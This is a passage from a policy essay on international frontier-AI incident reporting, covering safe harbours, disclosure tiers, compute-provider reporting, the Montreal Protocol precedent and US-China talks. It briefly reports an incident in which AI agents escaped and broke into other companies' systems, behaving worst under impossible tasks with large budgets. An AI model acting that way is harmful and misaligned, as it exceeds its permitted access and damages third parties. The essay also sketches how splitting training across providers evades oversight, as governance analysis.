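Voluntary channels would remain useful for everything the list leaves out, and for people outside the companies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a mix of reporting systems, and also discusses reports from journalists, watchdogs and the public. California already lets the public report possible safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services (California Governor's Office, 2025).

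### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that an authority will not, within stated limits, use information reported in good faith to punish whoever reported it. OpenAI's experience shows why developers might want one. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company demanding more details of the breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (CyberScoop). California followed with its own subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is best to write down as little as possible.

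Critics of safe harbours fear they will protect negligent developers. A developer could run dangerous tests with poor security, report each escape promptly and never be held liable for any of them. Victims who sue could also be barred from using the best evidence of what went wrong.

How much liability a safe harbour waives in practice depends on how likely the authorities are to discover the incident on their own. Suppose a developer expects to lose 50 units of money in penalties and lawsuits if it reports an incident, and 150 if it hides the incident and someone finds out.

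| | Near miss inside the company, 10% chance of discovery | Breach of another company, 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from hiding it | 15 | 135 |
| Loss from reporting it, no safe harbour | 50 | 50 |
| Loss from reporting it, with safe harbour | 10 | 10 |

The developer hides the near miss without a safe harbour, but reports it if a safe harbour cuts the loss from reporting to 10. The developer's expected loss from such an event falls only from 15 to 10, so the authorities give up little deterrence and gain a report. The developer reports the breach with or without a safe harbour, so offering one would only reduce its loss by 40 and weaken its incentive to prevent the next breach.

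Safe harbours therefore suit near misses that stay inside a company, and should not cover an attack on someone else's systems. The FAA similarly excludes accidents, and its other conditions would also work for AI. The developer would have to report quickly, and would lose the protection if it had acted knowingly or recklessly, or if the same failure recurred after it promised a repair. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts, so a victim could still obtain logs and question staff. With those limits, a negligent developer could use the safe harbour once or twice but could not rely on it.

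European law offers much less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for serious incidents makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps a company in court, but does not by itself stop the AI Office from using the report's contents to open an investigation.

The choice of recipient could reassure developers further. NASA gained pilots' trust because it could not punish them, and an AI regime could similarly send reports of near misses to a government institute that tests models but does not regulate them. The institute would pass on the lessons, but would identify a company to the regulator only in cases outside the safe harbour. However, the regulator might then learn too late that one developer keeps having the same near miss.

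### Trade secrets, security and military use

Developers have good reason to keep some information from competitors, but incident reports seldom need to include it. For example, according to OpenAI's account of the breach, its agents behaved worst when they had a task that may have been impossible and a very large budget for working on it. Any developer can use that finding without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

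Sometimes the cause is the training method, and a company could then label the most embarrassing part of the story a trade secret. Investigators should see that part anyway and judge whether readers need it. METR and Redwood did something close to this. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, which is much more informative than a blacked-out paragraph.

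Reports of security flaws should be published after a delay. A detailed account of how agents escaped may help other people's agents escape, so it should first go only to people who can fix the flaw. Software security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days before they publish, and a similar limit would stop a developer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by leaving it unfixed. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon should stay secret, because no fix would make it safe to publish. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could report such capabilities to only some parts of government. An authority could also read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises rather than collect copies, since a central archive of every frontier model's weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies.

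Governments will insist on exempting military use, as they have in other fields. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft, the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for an AI model than for an aircraft or a reactor, because a developer can sell the same model to an army and a bank. If the exemption applied to the whole model, a developer could escape reporting by signing one defence contract. The exemption should apply only to the particular military use, so that the developer still reports on the model's general abilities and how it tested them.

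Governments are sometimes willing to disclose even military accidents. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but all five of the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said they intend to. Governments could make a similar promise to warn each other if a military AI agent escapes and could damage systems abroad.

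### What each audience would receive

A layered scheme could combine these rules:

| Information | Public | National authority | Foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity report | Everything except justified redactions | Full version | Public version, and answers to questions |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Summary of methods and results | Full results and logs | Methods and main results |
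| Serious incident | Short notice, then the investigators' findings | Immediate notice and all evidence | Immediate notice if it may affect them, then the findings |
| Near miss | Lessons, without the developer's name | Full report under the safe harbour | Causes and lessons |
| Unrepaired security flaw | Nothing until the repair or the deadline | Details, to the cybersecurity agency | Details, if their own systems are exposed |
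| Architecture and training data | Nothing | Inspection when an incident requires it | Nothing |
| Military use | Number of reports withheld | Details, to officials with clearance | Warning of danger to systems abroad |

Developers could still face some public pressure to deal with near misses even if the reports are confidential. The standard could require developers to report near misses and repair their causes by an agreed date. The public conformity report would then show customers and insurers whether a developer had met its deadlines, without describing the events.

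Foreign authorities need more information than the public does because agents cross borders easily, as the German wiki's owners discovered. They also need reports that they can combine. The European Commission is seeking to align its incident reporting with the OECD's common framework, and Singapore's proposed pilot could test a shared form. Chinese developers would need a new category of report. The Future of Life Institute notes that China's rules already require them to report unlawful content and misuse by users, but these duties do not directly concern catastrophic failures.

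A safe harbour also has to apply in every country that receives the report. If California promised not to penalise a developer for a near miss, then sent the details to the European Commission, which could fine the developer, California's promise would give the developer little protection. Authorities should agree to respect the protection before they receive protected reports. Otherwise developers will write every report as if the strictest recipient could penalise them for it.

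## Which countries take part, and what makes joining worthwhile

An international regime, including any promise to respect safe harbours, binds only the governments that join. A government may hesitate to join for fear that its developers will bear costs that foreign competitors avoid. Scholefield and colleagues cite this kind of competitive pressure as one reason researchers prefer international agreements to national laws. The fear is exaggerated for reporting alone, because writing a report costs far less than delaying a model. It is more reasonable if reporting leads to stricter rules, as many of its supporters hope.

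### Moving and splitting training

The EU's AI Act covers frontier models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so a developer cannot avoid it by using a data centre abroad. But a developer that never sells its model could train it in a country without a reporting law and use it there for research, and authorities elsewhere might never learn that the model exists. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that rules in one country alone could drive customers, and especially the riskiest projects, to countries with less oversight. Some governments may welcome them, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

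Splitting a training run between countries does not remove the duty to report, because the European and American laws count all the computing power that goes into a model. But it makes a missing report harder to notice. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer needs 30,000 chips for 100 days to reach it. The developer could rent the chips from a provider in one country for 50 days, then move the half-trained model to a provider in another country for the other 50. Each provider would record only half the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure the rate of use, which would show both that the customer was working fast enough to cross the threshold. But if the developer rents 15,000 chips from each provider at the same time, the rate at each one halves too. To detect the full run, someone would then have to compare the two providers' records or notice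 the data passing between the data centres.

This is the main reason Robert Trager wants compute providers, as well as developers, to report internationally. Providers know from their billing records who each customer is, how many chips it used, and for how long. Heim and colleagues think providers could also learn to tell from chip activity whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. Provider reports can therefore show that a developer owes a conformity report, but not whether the developer ran the tests described in that report.

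To protect customers' confidentiality, Trager proposes that providers share only metadata where possible and build on the methods they already use to detect crimes such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would give customers more privacy, but a customer who split work between two providers at the same time would go unreported, because neither provider would see anything suspicious.

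Trager also cautions that states may need exemptions for national security, which would create a similar gap. If one of the two data centres is exempt, the other's records show a training run half its real size. States could reduce this problem by declaring how much computing power their reports leave out, without revealing what they used it for.

Governments may also not trust each other with the data. Heim and colleagues point out that China's intelligence law obliges companies to help the state when asked, and that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. For allies, they propose that a provider report to the government of the customer's home country, which would then share some of the information with the provider's government. An American provider with a German customer, for example, would report to the German government,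 which would inform the US government. Rivals are unlikely to trust each other enough for this.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for getting nearly every country to report. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within nine months of the end of each year, every party must report how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. Since one country's exports are another's imports, comparing countries' figures can reveal errors.

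The protocol has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. In recent years all but a few have filed their data by the time of the annual meeting. Reporting was much patchier at first, partly because many developing countries had nobody to collect the figures. Richer parties set up a fund that has since spent billions of dollars helping poorer ones comply, including by paying for national ozone offices. China and India had refused to join without such help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments agreed on the fund.

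Parties also may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, and they restricted imports of some products containing them. These rules prevented countries that stayed out from taking over the market that the parties were giving up. The protocol exempts outside countries that meet its limits and report their data, so a country can avoid the trade restrictions by complying, even if it does not sign.

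Frontier AI resembles CFCs in some ways. A few companies make the product, most countries only buy it, and the harm can cross borders. But AI is harder to track, because anyone can download a model, while governments can measure chemical shipments at a port. Manufacturers also found substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing else to sell. The United States, one of the largest CFC producers, pushed for the Montreal Protocol, but it now opposes global rules on AI.

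Scientists can also check reports on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted against illegal producers. No comparable measurement would show that an AI developer had skipped a safety test.

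The protocol shows that money and trade rules can produce nearly universal reporting. It does not show that reporting alone changes conduct, because it also sets binding limits on the chemicals. An AI fund could be much smaller, since few countries have frontier developers. It would mainly pay for officials who can read and question reports, and for access to test results. The September call for control of frontier AI similarly sought access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

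### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade in a similar way. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws meet minimum safety standards and whose regulators can enforce them. It would not certify companies or their models. The international bodies for aviation and money laundering likewise assess countries and leave companies to national regulators. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs.

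States often fail to impose sanctions because each would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. If one of ten certified states kept buying from an uncertified one, it would lose its own certificate, and the other nine would have to close their markets to it. Enforcement would then be the default, and a state would need a special decision to avoid it. But if one large market left, others could follow, leaving only a weaker agreement or none at all.

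Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so they wouldn't need to build their own technical agencies. The countries with the most advanced AI industries might get reserved seats on its board, as countries with the most advanced nuclear industries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The import ban is too broad to work as written. A customs officer cannot tell which chatbot a car company used to write part of its software or draft a contract. Stopping companies from selling or hosting the models themselves would be easier. Trager and colleagues also describe a licensing system for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Licensing goes well beyond reporting, but their structure does not depend on it. The organisation could certify a state that requires conformity reports, checks a reasonable share of them and answers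 other regulators' questions.

### Equivalence, common reports and clubs

Governments can cooperate without creating a new organisation. Under equivalence, one jurisdiction accepts that a company satisfies its rules by complying with another's. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended this for a bill the UK government was then preparing. The UK would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. To limit that power, the bill would cover only developers whose AI could foreseeably do substantial harm in the UK.

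Recognizing another country's reporting law as equivalent takes little effort, but a developer will prefer to comply with the easiest law that others accept. A government should therefore consider both what the foreign law requires and how the regulator uses the reports, and review its decision regularly. Courts can also intervene. Heim and colleagues recount that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

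A common report requires less of governments. Each keeps its own laws, penalties and right to ask questions, but accepts the same reporting form. This saves developers work and makes their answers comparable, and no government has to trust another's judgement. It is probably the easiest arrangement to begin with.

A club of willing states could go further, because allies are more willing to share sensitive information and can agree faster. But outsiders may see the club's standards as less legitimate and have less reason to follow them. Trager and colleagues suggest combining a minimum standard for all countries with stricter ones among allies. The United States already forms AI clubs for other purposes. In November 2026, it agreed with eight partners to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard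 Accord* (2026). Members could add safety reporting to such an agreement, but China would see the reporting as part of an effort to contain it.

### One report in three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer in San Francisco releases a model in California, the EU and Kenya on 1 March 2027. All three have agreed on a common reporting form, and Kenya has passed a short law that accepts it. The form and the Kenyan law are hypothetical, but the Californian and European deadlines are real.

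| Part of the report | California | EU | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on shared measures | Published by release day | Full version to the AI Office by release day | Public version filed with the regulator |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Public summary | Full results | Public summary, with questions through the AI Office |
| Local additions | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Remaining measures in the Code of Practice | Local contact for emergencies |
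| Serious cybersecurity breach without injuries | Usually no report | Within five days | Copy of the EU report |

Suppose three jurisdictions each ask about 40 measures, 25 of which are the same for all three. Separate reports would need 120 answers. A common report would need 70, made up of 25 shared answers and 15 more for each jurisdiction. If Kenya accepts the answers to the EU's 15 additional questions in place of its own, the total falls to 55.

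Kenya gains more from the information than from the saving. Suppose the model's agents break into a bank in Frankfurt and another in Nairobi, and nobody is hurt. California would probably receive no report, but Kenya would learn of the breach when the AI Office did. A false answer on a shared measure would also expose the developer to the largest of the three penalties, so Kenya could benefit from the threat of a European fine even if its own courts could never collect one that large.

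California would need few changes, because its law already lets developers put the required information in a larger document. The AI Office would have to accept the common answers as part of the developer's Model Report and obtain the developer's permission to share some details with Kenya. Permission could be a condition of using the common form.

### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI incidents, but not to report to other countries on their developers' safety practices. In September 2026, they announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements by the two governments. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement was a single page with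 little detail.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he rejected "robust" regulation, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the word as "globalist". He might accept a light reporting duty if he objects only to robust rules, but not if he objects to all international ones.

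President Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements make China sound more open to a common standard, although a government can praise shared standards without consequence until someone asks to see how its own developers apply them.

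Earlier talks between the United States and China are a reason for caution. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are promises about conduct, and neither government has to show the other that it is keeping them.

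Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. A modest first step would be to agree on what counts as a frontier model, which the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two countries to discuss, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A shared definition would be valuable because Chinese and American reporting laws cover different sets of companies. With one in place, the two countries could use the incident channel to exchange a few agreed facts about each serious failure.

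Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country takes over the G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc.

### Going ahead without them

A regime without the American government can still reach American companies. The EU's AI Office, for example, did not need Washington's consent to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller markets have to act together. As in the earlier examples, suppose that following the standard costs a developer 40, and that the developer earns 10 in each of five countries. No single country can persuade the developer to adopt the standard by threatening to close its market, but all five can together, because the developer would then stand to lose 50. The threat works only if the five countries are willing to do without the developer's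 model, at least for a while.

Market access will spread some safety measures better than others. A developer secures a model's weights, or tests the model for dangerous abilities, once for all its customers, so a European requirement to do so also protects people in Brazil. But if a country requires stricter limits on what the model will answer, the developer can apply them in that country alone. A regime without the United States or China should therefore focus its reports on practices inside the company, such as security and testing.

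The same countries have less influence over a Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home. Trager and colleagues, and Heim and colleagues, would make access to advanced chips depend on joining, as an added incentive, but that requires American cooperation, and American policy is moving in another direction. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. If Chinese developers cannot get the chips however careful they are, the prospect of access gives them no reason to report. The limits may also push more of their training into Chinese data centres, where foreign authorities would see less of it.

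### Open-weight models and state projects

Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how to treat such models among the issues the two countries still need to address. An import ban cannot keep the weights out, and nobody can recall them once they are public, so the developer has to file its report before publishing them. If the developer refuses, a government could require the first company that hosts the model commercially to test it and file a report. The host could describe the model's abilities and its own safeguards, but not how the developer trained or secured the model.

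Caputo and colleagues recommend offering free evaluations and safety certification to open-weight developers to encourage them to take part. This would attract a small laboratory that wants customers to trust its model more than a developer that expects a bad result.

State projects are harder to include. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Many national laws also exclude these systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that governments often do not publish their rules on AI in defence, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. If reporting became burdensome, a government might move a company's most advanced work into a state project to keep it secret. Members could at least agree to declare that such projects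 exist, apply the same safety measures to them, and have officials with security clearance check the results, though other states would have to take much of this on trust.

### Would a regime do more harm than good?

Critics object that rules written for the largest companies protect them from competition. A report that costs $3 million a year would take 0.6% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.03% at one that earns $10 billion. Caputo and colleagues reply that rules at the frontier put the burden on a few large developers and let smaller companies build on the large developers' models with less worry about safety. This reply works for start-ups that buy access to a model, but not for those that want to train a rival one. A common report would help those start-ups by replacing several national ones, and governments could give them free testing tools.

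Leaking secrets is a more serious danger for an international body than for a national regulator. Trager and colleagues would have home governments inspect developers, so the international body would not see most technical details. It would still need some of those details to write good standards. For example, a method that makes training ten times more efficient also makes any compute threshold ten times too high, but a developer would not want its competitors to learn of the method. Its government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, though other states would then have less reason to agree. Trager and colleagues expect frontier states to withhold some information even when sharing it would serve the public.

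An international text can also make a weak standard hard to change, because governments that struggled to agree on it may not want to reopen it. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by letting its parties tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. At first it required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, but by 1992 the parties had agreed that richer countries would stop producing them by 1996. The United States would probably not let other states vote on binding rules for its AI developers, but governments could more easily agree to update the questions in a report every year. They should also treat the common standard as a minimum, so that any country can ask for more.

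Competition law makes it risky for developers to write and enforce standards themselves. A promise among rivals to delay releases until their models pass certain tests can look like an agreement to restrict supply. If a state imposes the duty, each company is obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. This reduces the antitrust risk, but companies could still use reports or meetings about them to coordinate prices and release dates. Regulators should therefore keep release plans confidential and publish each conformity report only when the model comes out.
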